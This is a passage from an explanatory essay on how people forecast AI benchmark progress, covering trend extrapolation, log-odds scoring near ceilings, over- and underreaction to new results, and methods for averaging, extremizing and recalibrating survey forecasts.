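LEAP's question about the longest 80% time horizon shows how much a forecast depends on the rule a person uses to extend the trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and about 8.4 months of the year remained. The figures below are arithmetic and don't describe how any respondent reasoned.

| Way of continuing from 1.5 hours | Value on 31 December 2026 |
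|---|---|
| Straight line, if the last doubling took seven months | 2.4 hours |
| Straight line, if the last doubling took four months | 3.1 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

METR's older trend was a doubling about every seven months, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 3.4 hours for experts, which matches the older trend almost exactly, though few of them may have had it in mind. The superforecasters' 3.5 hours implies a doubling slightly faster than every seven months. Todd predicted about 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, which is close to the four-month trend.

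The public's median of 3 hours implies one doubling in a little over eight months. Someone who noticed the recent four-month doubling and extended it in a straight line would get almost the same number. Other respondents may have just doubled the number on the screen. The median can't distinguish these explanations, but asking for a forecast for a second date could. By the end of 2027, doubling every 8.4 months would give about 8 hours, while the straight line would give about 5.

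The public's median date for the first eight-hour time horizon was 2037, which is too late for exponential growth bias to explain. Someone who ignored compounding and extended the increase from 1.5 to 3 hours in a straight line would still forecast eight hours in spring 2029.

This calculation can mislead even careful forecasters, because the record stays flat until a better model appears and then jumps. If the 1.5-hour record was already two months old in April, growth should be counted from the earlier date, and the year-end values become 4.2 hours for a seven-month doubling and 9.1 hours for a four-month one. For the same reason, the jump to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May doesn't mean that time horizons were doubling every 18 days.

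### Scores that can't exceed 100%

A test score can't keep doubling, so it needs a different curve. If a model solves a share p of the problems, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Steady progress in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor each period. A model that starts at 2% and doubles its odds every period would score 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91% and 95%. Every step is the same size in log-odds, but the score rises by 2 points at first, 17 in the middle and 4 at the end.

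Todd blames some of his low forecasts on misreading the start of such a curve. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that a year early. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected this mistake and stopped expecting a return to the slower trend. This is one experienced forecaster's account of his own errors, but people with less practice could easily read early scores the same way.

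Todd's comparison works only for scores near zero, where doubling the score roughly doubles the odds. Doubling a score of 60% would give 120%, which is impossible. On the log-odds scale, an increase from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to about 18%, or from 40% to about 58%.

The table compares the two methods on FrontierMath results. Each method extends the change between two earlier scores in a straight line, one using the scores themselves and the other using their log-odds. The dates are approximate, and the forecasts are again calculated by arithmetic.

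| Scores used | Forecast for | Straight line | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in June 2024, 19% in April 2025 | End of 2025 | 34% | 76% | 41% |
| 19% in April 2025, 29% in August 2025 | December 2025 | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| 19% in April 2025, 41% in December 2025 | September 2026 | 66% | 70% | 94%, on revised problems |
| 19% in April 2025, 41% in December 2025 | December 2027 | 107% | 95% | – |

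Log-odds did far worse than a straight line in the first row. Scores near zero contain very little information, and the log-odds scale magnifies every error in them. If the June 2024 score had been 2%, the log-odds forecast would have been 64%. That difference is three correct answers on a test of about 300 problems, and it would have changed the straight-line forecast by only about one point. Log-odds can stop people from dismissing early gains as tiny, but two early scores are too few to support a forecast.

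Between about 20% and 60%, the two methods give similar answers. Near 100% they diverge again, and the straight line soon predicts a score above 100%. Respondents are right to damp the trend there, because equal steps in log-odds produce smaller and smaller gains in score.

### When the curve itself is wrong

A log-odds curve levels off at 100%, but many tests have a lower ceiling because some of their problems are faulty. Suppose a model has improved from 60% to 80%. An equal step in log-odds would take it to 91% if the highest possible score is 100%. If a tenth of the problems are impossible to pass, and the curve is adjusted to level off at 90%, the same calculation gives 87%.

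Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Some of AI Digest's respondents argued that scores climb quickly on the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and the group's median forecast of 88% was 7 points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were to blame, because estimates put them at 5% to 10% of the test and the models it had tried had together solved 87% of the problems. But in a February 2026 audit, which Epoch AI's later page *SWE-bench Verified* covers, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass those problems, the highest possible score would be 84%. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, since models had together solved 87%.

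Respondents can also overlook a publicly known maximum score. According to Epoch AI, the theoretical maximum on the machine learning test RE-Bench is about 1.82, yet some people in AI Digest's survey predicted higher scores. The organisers had given the limits for the individual tasks under "more info", which respondents may not have opened. Stating the maximum next to the question would be an easy fix.

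Once a test is close to its ceiling, its scores are a poor measure of further progress. A rise from 98% to 99% is as large in log-odds as one from 50% to 67%, but on 300 problems it could come from three lucky answers. Models may also keep improving in ways the test can't detect, so a flat line at the top is weak evidence that AI progress has slowed.

Extending a curve cannot predict changes to the test. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, and the test's organisers then remove ten faulty ones it had failed. Its score rises from 70% to 78% although the model is the same. Such a change could explain part of the gap between the 70% predicted for FrontierMath using log-odds and the 94% that AI reached. Survey organisers can guard against this by naming the version of the test in the question and, if the problems change, by scoring old and new models on both versions.

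## Overreaction to recent change and slow updating

Respondents also have to decide how far to change a forecast when a new result arrives. Suppose two people forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and then saw METR's May result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1.5 hours. The first person expects a similar jump every month and raises her forecast to about 14 hours. The second raises his to 3.5 hours. If the longest horizon is 6 hours at the end of the year, her forecast will have been too high and his too low.

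People call both errors "momentum". The first person has a momentum bias because she gives too much weight to the latest change. The second person updates slowly, so he will probably have to keep revising his forecast upward. A researcher could improve the first person's forecast by shrinking the revision and the second person's by enlarging it, but swapping the corrections would make both forecasts worse.

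### Comparing errors with revisions

One forecast can't show which of these errors a person makes. LEAP's public forecast for FrontierMath was too low, but respondents could have misjudged the growth curve without ignoring any news. The standard test requires two forecasts of the same outcome, made at different times. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the outcome minus the second forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, look for a relationship between them across many forecasts:

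error = c + β × revision + chance.

If forecasters make full use of the available information, their revisions say nothing about the errors that remain, and β is zero. A positive β means that after people raise their forecasts, the outcome tends to be higher still, so they underreacted. A negative β means that they went too far. Here are two examples of each:

| Forecaster | First forecast | Second forecast | Revision | Outcome | Error |
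|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreacts | 40 | 50 | +10 | 60 | +10 |
| Underreacts | 40 | 35 | −5 | 30 | −5 |
| Overreacts | 40 | 60 | +20 | 50 | −10 |
| Overreacts | 40 | 30 | −10 | 35 | +5 |

The first forecaster always revises half as much as necessary, which gives a β of 1, while the second revises twice as much as necessary, which gives a β of −0.5. Someone who makes k times the right revision has a β of (1 − k)/k, so k is 1/(1 + β).

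The constant c matters for AI because a constant bias can look like slow updating. Someone whose forecasts are always 10 points too low, however much they have just revised them, has a c of 10 and a β of zero, so they are biased but not slow to update. Telling the two problems apart requires a mixture of large and small revisions, preferably including some downward ones. If nearly all revisions are upward and nearly all outcomes are higher than forecast, as has often happened with AI recently, the results from a handful of questions will fit either explanation.

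When Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, they found a β of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. The average forecast therefore moved only about 45% as far as it should have. One explanation is that some forecasters don't update at all in a given quarter. If a share λ of them keep their old information and the rest are fully up to date, then

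new average = (1 − λ) × up-to-date forecast + λ × old average.

Rearranging this shows that the up-to-date forecast exceeds the new average by λ/(1 − λ) times the revision, so β equals λ/(1 − λ). A β of 1.23 implies that about 55% of forecasters keep their old information each quarter, and that the average forecaster updates every six to seven months. The same β would also result if everyone updated every quarter but gave new evidence less than half the weight in their forecasts because it is noisy.

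Professionals might also revise too little because clients dislike forecasters who often change their forecasts. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar patterns in consumers' expectations and in those implied by financial markets, so concern for reputation is unlikely to be the main cause. They also found that professionals reacted much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which everyone knew about. If the public behaves the same way, people should revise their AI forecasts faster in response to a widely discussed chatbot than to a record score on a mathematics test.

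Researchers who know β can correct the average forecast, though the gain may be small. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a study by Christopher Crowe, which found that adjusting professional forecasts for their latest revision would have reduced the mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

### Expecting the latest change to continue

The clearest evidence of momentum bias outside the laboratory comes from the stock market. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compares six surveys of US stock market expectations, which together covered 1963 to 2011. Four surveyed individual investors or consumers, one surveyed chief financial officers, and one summarised investment newsletters. All of these groups tended to expect higher returns after the market had risen. In the Gallup survey of individual investors, a 20% rise over the past year increased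 the expected return for the next year by about 1.8 percentage points. Averaged over the six surveys, the return from a year earlier had about a tenth as much influence as the latest quarter's.

The Gallup answers imply that investors expected the highest returns in January 2000, at about 14% for the coming year, shortly before a long fall in share prices. Their implied expectation was lowest in February 2009, at about 4%, just before a strong recovery. Higher expectations preceded lower returns in all six surveys, although the relationship was statistically clear in only two. If expectations had been accurate on average, each extra point of expected return would have come with an extra point of actual return.

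Last year's stock market return barely predicts next year's, so investors were extending a pattern that hardly exists. AI progress is more persistent, and giving weight to recent gains is often sensible. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) tested how much this difference matters by generating series whose persistence they controlled. Each new value was the previous value multiplied by a persistence ρ between 0 and 1, plus random noise. The latest value is useless for predicting the next one when ρ is 0, and is the best available forecast when ρ is 1.

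The researchers recruited 207 Mechanical Turk workers and randomly assigned each a series with one of six levels of persistence. The workers saw 40 past values, then made forecasts for 40 rounds, seeing the new value after each one. They earned more for accurate forecasts. The instructions described the series only as a "stable random process", so the workers had to judge its persistence from the data. The table shows the persistence implied by their forecasts, with an example in which the latest value is 40 and the long-run average is zero.

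| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Best forecast | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |

People distinguished between the series, but not enough. They overreacted most when the latest value was least useful for predicting later ones, and hardly at all when the series was fully persistent. In other versions of the experiment, they overreacted more when forecasting further ahead. Technical knowledge didn't reduce the overreaction. The researchers repeated the task with 204 electrical engineering and computer science students at MIT and told half of them what kind of process had produced the data. Those students overreacted about as much as the other half.

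Drawing attention away from the latest value did reduce overreaction. This worked both when the screen showed a line at the long-run average and when people had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. An AI survey could similarly show a longer history of results. However, Wagenaar and Timmers found that people who saw more points on an exponential curve predicted less growth, so a longer history might reduce overreaction but make people underestimate exponential growth even more.

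None of the laboratory series had an upward trend, which limits how far the results apply to AI. The record on a test can't fall, so its level is completely persistent, and the experiment gives no reason to expect people to overreact to it. The increases are much less regular. A record may double in one month and then stay the same for five. Someone who expects increases like the latest one to continue makes the same kind of mistake as the workers who saw a series with low persistence.

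### Averages that underreact while individuals overreact

These findings seem to contradict the inflation forecasts, which moved too little, partly because the inflation result was for an average. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) tested both average and individual forecasts, using 22 series of professional forecasts of US economic data such as GDP, unemployment and interest rates. β was positive in 17 series for the average forecast but negative in 14 for individuals. For the total size of the economy, for example, β was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals. Not every series showed this reversal, and forecasts of unemployment underreacted at both levels.

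The two results are compatible if forecasters have different information. Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a forecast of 40. Anna learns about one development that will raise or lower the outcome by 10, and Ben learns about another, unrelated one. Neither knows what the other has learned. Both overreact, and change their forecasts by 15 instead of 10. The four cases are equally likely:

| Anna's news | Ben's news | Anna's forecast | Ben's forecast | Average | Outcome |
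|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| +10 | −10 | 55 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| −10 | +10 | 25 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| −10 | −10 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |

When Anna raises her forecast to 55, the outcome is either 60 or 40, which averages 50, so she has raised it too far and her β is −1/3. When the average forecast rises to 55, the outcome is always 60, so the average hasn't risen far enough and its β is +1/3. Anna overreacts to her own news and doesn't react at all to Ben's, and only the average forecast reflects both errors.

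This explanation probably matters less for lay forecasts of AI, because respondents mostly draw on the same news and products. If the public's average forecast moves too slowly, the more likely reasons are that many people haven't heard about the latest results or didn't change their minds when they did. In the laboratory, participants saw every new value on the screen. People may therefore overreact to a number printed next to the question even if they are slow to react to news they have to find themselves.

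Evidence on individuals is mixed. Fuhrer studied individual answers from professional forecasters and from American consumers in the University of Michigan's survey, and found that both groups significantly underreacted to new information. In an experiment with a simple statistical series, *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation* (Landier, Ma and Thesmar, 2018) found signs of both extrapolation and reluctance to change earlier forecasts, but extrapolation was stronger.

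Careless answers can also look like overreaction. If someone means 50 but types 60, the revision becomes 10 points higher and the error 10 points lower, which pushes β down even if the person's beliefs were reasonable. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against this by comparing revisions for one date with errors for another, and still found overreaction. Paid survey-takers probably make more of these mistakes than professional economists, so anyone who finds a negative β among them should run the same check.

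### What LEAP's repeated question shows

LEAP has included one question about AI's long-term impact twice, about nine months apart. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Respondents gave the probability that AI would be at each level in 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute used these probabilities to calculate an average expected level for each group.

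| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.07 is equivalent to moving 7 percentage points of probability up by one level, and the superforecasters' change is equivalent to moving 39 points. The superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest result was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" by 2026. The public started with the lowest expectations and changed them the least, so the gap between it and the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

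This pattern is consistent with slow updating by the public. All three groups experienced the same nine months, in which AI exceeded several of the public's forecasts for specific tests, but the public revised its views less than the two groups with more knowledge or better records. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, since nobody knows what AI's impact will be in 2040. The table below shows how far off the 2026 forecasts would be under three possible outcomes.

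| AI's level in 2040 | Experts' error | Superforecasters' error | Public's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.06 | −0.89 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.11 | +0.75 |
| 9 | +0.94 | +1.11 | +1.75 |

If AI turns out to be a technology of the decade, the public will have been right to change its forecasts so little, and the superforecasters will have overreacted to an eventful year. The laboratory results make such an overreaction a serious possibility, since people overreacted more when forecasting further ahead. Even a definite result in 2040 would provide only one forecast error for each group, far too few to estimate β.

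It is also unknown how much respondents should have revised their forecasts, because the question concerns AI's effect on society. Someone could accept every new test result and still expect the same social impact, perhaps because they think businesses will be slow to adopt AI. Some of the change in forecasts is probably noise. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point, but 11% lowered it by more than one point. The institute's summary gives no margin of error for the average changes.

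### Looking for slow updating before the outcome is known

Researchers can look for slow updating without waiting until 2040. If a person's last revision helps predict their next one, they could have made part of the next one earlier. LEAP has only one revision on the impact question so far, and a third survey would provide a second. Two revisions in the same direction would still be weak evidence of slow updating, because two unrelated pieces of news would produce them half the time. A convincing test needs many rounds, or many questions that don't all depend on the same news.

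Repeated forecast changes in one direction are hard to interpret, even when the forecasters are experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence. In two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date moved 13 years earlier for machines that outperform humans at every task and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence for early arrival. But repeated moves in one direction could also mean that forecasters keep updating too slowly, and a 48-year change in one year could be an overreaction. The methods also respond to much of the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

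Repeated revisions in the same direction can be correct. Suppose an AI milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't already. After five years without it, the chance that it arrives by the original deadline is only 29%. A calibrated forecaster will have lowered the probability every year, and these small decreases balance the chance that the milestone arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. Anyone who studied only milestones that hadn't yet arrived would mistake this for slow updating.

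An experiment on questions that resolve soon would give a clearer answer. Researchers could ask people to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, then show a randomly chosen half of them a new METR result and ask everyone again. The difference between the two halves' revisions would show how much the result changed people's forecasts, and the year-end value would show which half was closer. METR's May update accidentally created a version of this experiment because it came out while LEAP's survey was still open, but people who answer in a survey's last days may differ from those who answer earlier. Repeating the randomised version over several years and with several kinds of test would show whether the public usually updates too little or too much.

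## Combining many forecasts into one

Survey organisers rarely know whether a particular respondent overreacts or updates too slowly, so they can't correct each person's answer. Averaging the answers cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person but leaves the mistakes that everyone shares. Correcting those usually takes a record of past forecasts and results.

### What averaging removes

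Suppose many people predict the best score on an AI test. Each person's error has three parts. The first is a bias b that affects everyone on every question, such as a habit of expecting too little progress. The second affects everyone on one question but changes from question to question, perhaps because they all read the same misleading article. The third belongs to one person alone. If the second and third parts together have a variance of σ², and everyone shares a fraction ρ of it, then ρ is the correlation between two people's errors. Averaging n forecasts leaves the first two parts unchanged and divides the variance of the third by n. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

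b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

For example, suppose people guess 10 points too low on average, σ is 20 points and ρ is 0.1.

| Respondents | b² | ρσ² | (1 − ρ)σ²/n | Total | Square root of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 360 | 500 | 22.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 36 | 176 | 13.3 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 140.4 | 11.8 points |

Going from one respondent to ten reduces the typical error by 9 points, and adding 990 more reduces it by only another 1.4 points. Even if there were no bias, the average forecast of an unlimited number of these respondents would be no more accurate than the average of ten people whose errors were unrelated, because the variance of the first average, ρσ², equals that of the second, σ²/10.

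A survey's usual margin of error doesn't show this problem, because it is calculated from how much respondents disagree and so reflects only the last term of the formula. With 1,000 respondents, the margin in this example would be about 1.2 points either way, although the average typically misses by 12 points.

Real forecasts show a similar pattern. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers answered geopolitical questions over four years. Among volunteers who had no training and worked alone, averaging probabilities cancelled random errors, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. But it also made the forecasts too cautious and lost some useful information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Increasing the group from 5 people to 75 helped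 only slightly more. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median made forecasts much more accurate, but superforecasters as a group still underestimated AI progress.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean and log-odds

Ten people give the following probabilities that an AI model will pass a test by December: 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 95%. Perhaps the person who wrote 50% had no idea, and the person who wrote 95% misread the question. The table shows the results of four ways to combine the answers, before and after the lowest answer changes from 2% to one in a million.

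| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Average log-odds, converted back to a probability | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| Median | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The mean is higher than eight of the ten answers. When most people give low probabilities, a careless answer can be far too high but only slightly too low, so mistakes push the mean towards 50%. Such mistakes hardly affect the median as long as most respondents answer carefully, so the median is a sensible default for a lay survey. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle, even if some of the people who gave them know something important.

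The trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median, which helps in small samples. Satopää and colleagues found that enough trimming almost eliminated the bias that averaging adds to untrained volunteers' forecasts. It made almost no difference for superforecasters, who probably gave fewer extreme answers. But the researchers see no principled way to choose how much to trim for a single question, and an organiser who decides after seeing the answers could pick the amount that gives the result they want.

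Averaging log-odds gives more influence to answers near 0% and 100%. This is useful if a person who says 0.1% has a good reason for not saying 1%, but harmful if they added a zero by accident. A single answer of exactly 0% would bring the result to 0% whatever everyone else said. Satopää and colleagues avoided this by changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. They recommend averaging on a very similar scale, based on the normal distribution, because it reduced random error without adding bias. But their participants had volunteered for a long forecasting tournament. The median is safer for paid survey-takers, some of whom fail attention checks.

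*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a different objection to averaging log-odds. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, that method gives about 3.2%. But someone who thinks one of the experts is right and has no idea which should say 5.5%, the ordinary mean. The best method therefore depends on why people disagree. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same probability with some error.

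The same choice arises for quantities that double repeatedly. Guesses of 1, 3, 6, 15 and 40 hours have a mean of 13 hours, mostly because of the last guess. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 6.4 hours, and the median is 6 hours.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

If respondents give quantiles, one way to combine them is to average each quantile across respondents. Suppose Anna's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for the longest time horizon are 2, 3 and 4 hours, and Ben's are 6, 7 and 8 hours. The combined quantiles are then 4, 5 and 6 hours.

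The other method is to average the probabilities they give to each range of values. Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that the result will be below 3 hours, while Ben thinks this is almost impossible. The average probability is about 25%, so 3 hours is the combined 25% quantile. In the same way, the combined 75% quantile is about 7 hours. Both methods put the middle of the forecast at 5 hours, but the central range is 4 to 6 hours with the first and 3 to 7 with the second.

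*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that this difference is general. The two combined forecasts have the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the narrower one. Averaging probabilities makes the combined forecast more uncertain when the individual forecasts disagree, whereas averaging quantiles lets the disagreement cancel out as if it were error.

Non-experts' ranges are usually too narrow, as they were in Rothschild's study. Averaging their probabilities would partly correct this overconfidence, which averaging their quantiles would preserve. If everyone's ranges were already the right width, though, averaging probabilities could make the group's range too wide.

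Data from experts also favour averaging probabilities. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, compared this with averaging quantiles in 49 studies of expert judgment. Averaged quantiles failed a statistical test of calibration in 28 of the studies, while averaged probabilities failed it in two.

Taking the median of each quantile, as LEAP does in its summaries, has a similar effect to averaging quantiles. The result shows a typical respondent's uncertainty but not the disagreement between respondents. The public's median 75% quantile for FrontierMath was 35%, and the score reached 41%. If the organisers had combined the probabilities instead, the 75% quantile would probably have been higher and the result less surprising, but the wider range wouldn't have made the central forecast of 27% more accurate.

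### Making the average more extreme

A group's average can be too cautious even if every member is well calibrated. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Suppose Anna sees one flip land heads and Ben sees another do the same. Each should give the next flip a two-thirds chance of landing heads. Someone who had seen both flips would say three quarters, but the average of Anna's and Ben's forecasts is still two thirds.

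Extremizing corrects for this by moving an averaged probability p away from 50%:

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. An a of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and an a of about 1.6 raises a forecast of two thirds to three quarters. If ten people had each seen a different flip land heads, the right forecast would be eleven twelfths, which requires an a of about 3.5. If they had all watched the same flip, two thirds would be correct and a should be 1. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much separate evidence people have.

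*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this as one of its reasons. People who know they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50%, but the group as a whole may have much of what each member lacks. The other reason is that random errors push the mean towards 50%, as in the example with ten answers. This doesn't affect the median, so the median should need less extremizing.

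Baron and colleagues tested these ideas on 80 questions with two possible outcomes from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. On each question, they divided participants by how much expertise they claimed, then looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score.

| Self-rated expertise | Method | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
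|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median needed less extremizing than the mean, and forecasts from people who claimed more expertise needed less than forecasts from those who claimed less. After the correction, the less expert group scored slightly better than the more expert one. However, these scores overstate how well the method works, because Baron and colleagues chose each value of the extremizing parameter a using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. The less expert participants were also not typical of the public, since they had volunteered for a forecasting tournament and received some instruction in calibration.

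Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a related method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. They found that averaging the log-odds and multiplying the result by a constant was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the best constant for those data was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. An average forecast of 20% would become 17% with the lower value and 0.4% with the higher one.

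*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* questions the method partly because researchers are free to choose the constant. A value that works on one set of questions may fail on another. Baron and colleagues report that in their later research the best *a* was sometimes below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, an *a* of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score.

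The formula also assumes that 50% is the natural starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses rain in Phoenix, Arizona, to show why this can be wrong. It rains there on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 30% means people have seen signs of rain. If they have seen different signs, the combined forecast should be higher than 30%, but the usual formula with a = 2 lowers it to 16%. Doubling the distance from the 10% base rate in log-odds would raise it to 62%. Few kinds of AI milestone have a known base rate, so organisers could disagree about which way to move the forecast. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that averages of numerical forecasts need a similar correction, away from the value people would have expected without specific evidence.

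The case for extremizing is weaker when people share information, and Lichtendahl and colleagues show that the best combined forecast can even be less extreme than the average. Satopää and colleagues found signs of this in data from the Good Judgment Project, where they tested a method that estimates how much separate information people have and extremizes accordingly. The method was the best of the purely statistical ones for volunteers who worked alone, but it did worse than a simple average taken on the normal-distribution scale when nearly everyone belonged to the same team. Members of the public rarely discuss their survey answers in teams, but they still have most of their evidence about AI in common.

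Extremizing is most harmful when a group is on the wrong side of 50%. In the XPT, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that later happened. A single forecast of 9.7% for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.82. Extremizing with an a of 2 would lower the forecast to 1.1% and increase the squared error to 0.98. If the event didn't happen, the same change would reduce the squared error by only 0.009. Extremizing would therefore lower the average squared error only if fewer than about 5% of such events happened. It can make a cautious group more confident, but it can't be used to detect whether the group expects too little progress.

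### Recalibrating with past results

A researcher who knows how earlier forecasts turned out can correct for bias as well as caution. The usual way is to fit a straight line in log-odds:

new log-odds = m + s × old log-odds.

The number m moves every forecast up or down, and s makes forecasts more extreme if it is above 1 or less extreme if it is between 0 and 1. The extremizing formula is the special case in which m is 0. The table shows how different lines change three forecasts.

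| Original forecast | m = 0, s = 2 | m = 0, s = 0.5 | m = 1, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 25% | 23% |
| 30% | 16% | 40% | 54% |
| 60% | 69% | 55% | 80% |

If people consistently underestimate how often AI reaches milestones, m should be positive. With m = 1 and s = 1, the 9.7% forecast would become 23%, and its squared error would fall from 0.82 to 0.60.

A researcher can estimate m and s with logistic regression, using the group's forecasts on resolved questions to find the line that would have made the actual outcomes most likely. "Yes" has to mean the same kind of outcome in every question, or biases will cancel out in the fitting. A group that expects too little progress will give probabilities that are too low for "Will AI pass this test?" but too high for "Will AI fail this test?". Satopää and colleagues therefore rephrased their questions so that "yes" always meant a change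 from the status quo. In a survey on AI, it could always mean more progress.

They fitted a line like this on the normal-distribution scale and tested it on questions they hadn't used to fit it. Recalibration alone did about as well as more complicated methods that also gave more weight to recent forecasts or more accurate forecasters. But recalibration sometimes added random error when the outcome was further away, especially for untrained teams, which had the least data. Satopää and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the line fits chance results in the old questions that don't recur in new ones.

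Fitting a line to Ruth's ten forecasts from the discussion of Brier scores gives an extreme example of overfitting. Three of the five events she put at 80% happened, and none of the five she put at 10% did. The best-fitting line through these results is infinitely steep. It would turn every future forecast below 80% into 0% and every one above 80% into 100%.

The estimates improve slowly as the number of questions grows. The table shows the range of values that a forecast of 20% might take after recalibration if the original forecasts were already correct. It assumes that each event has about a 20% chance of happening, that the outcomes are independent, and that the researcher estimates only m, keeping s at 1.

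| Resolved questions | Likely range after recalibration |
|---|---|
| 25 | 9% to 40% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 16% to 24% |

Estimating s in addition to m would take more data. Surveying more people or adding questions that the same new model would settle doesn't solve the problem. A researcher with few results can reduce overfitting by pulling m towards 0 and s towards 1, which means correcting only part of the past error.

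Even a large track record helps correct forecasts only if the same bias continues, and households' bias on inflation reversed in 2021. A correction based on two years of unexpectedly fast AI progress could make forecasts worse if progress slowed.

### Giving some people more weight

Organisers can give more weight to people who have forecast well before, instead of correcting the group's average. Satopää and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus a person's average Brier score and raised it to a power between 0 and 1 to get a weight. They also gave more weight to people who updated their forecasts more often. Two people with Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.40 have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.60, so if they updated equally often, the first would get at most 1.5 times the second's weight.

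Such weights reduced random error and helped somewhat with bias and missing information. But a weighted average always stays between the lowest and highest answers. If the better forecasters say 30%, the others say 20% and the right answer is 50%, no positive weights can raise the average above 30%. Recalibration can, which helps explain why it reduced bias more than weighting did. For superforecasters, equal weights did about as well as methods that used past performance, except shortly before questions resolved.

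A one-off public survey has no past results on which to base weights, unless respondents first take a test that identifies accurate forecasters. Organisers could instead base weights on what respondents say about themselves. Baron and colleagues improved the average Brier score by weighting participants by their self-rated expertise on each question and ignoring those who gave themselves the lowest rating.

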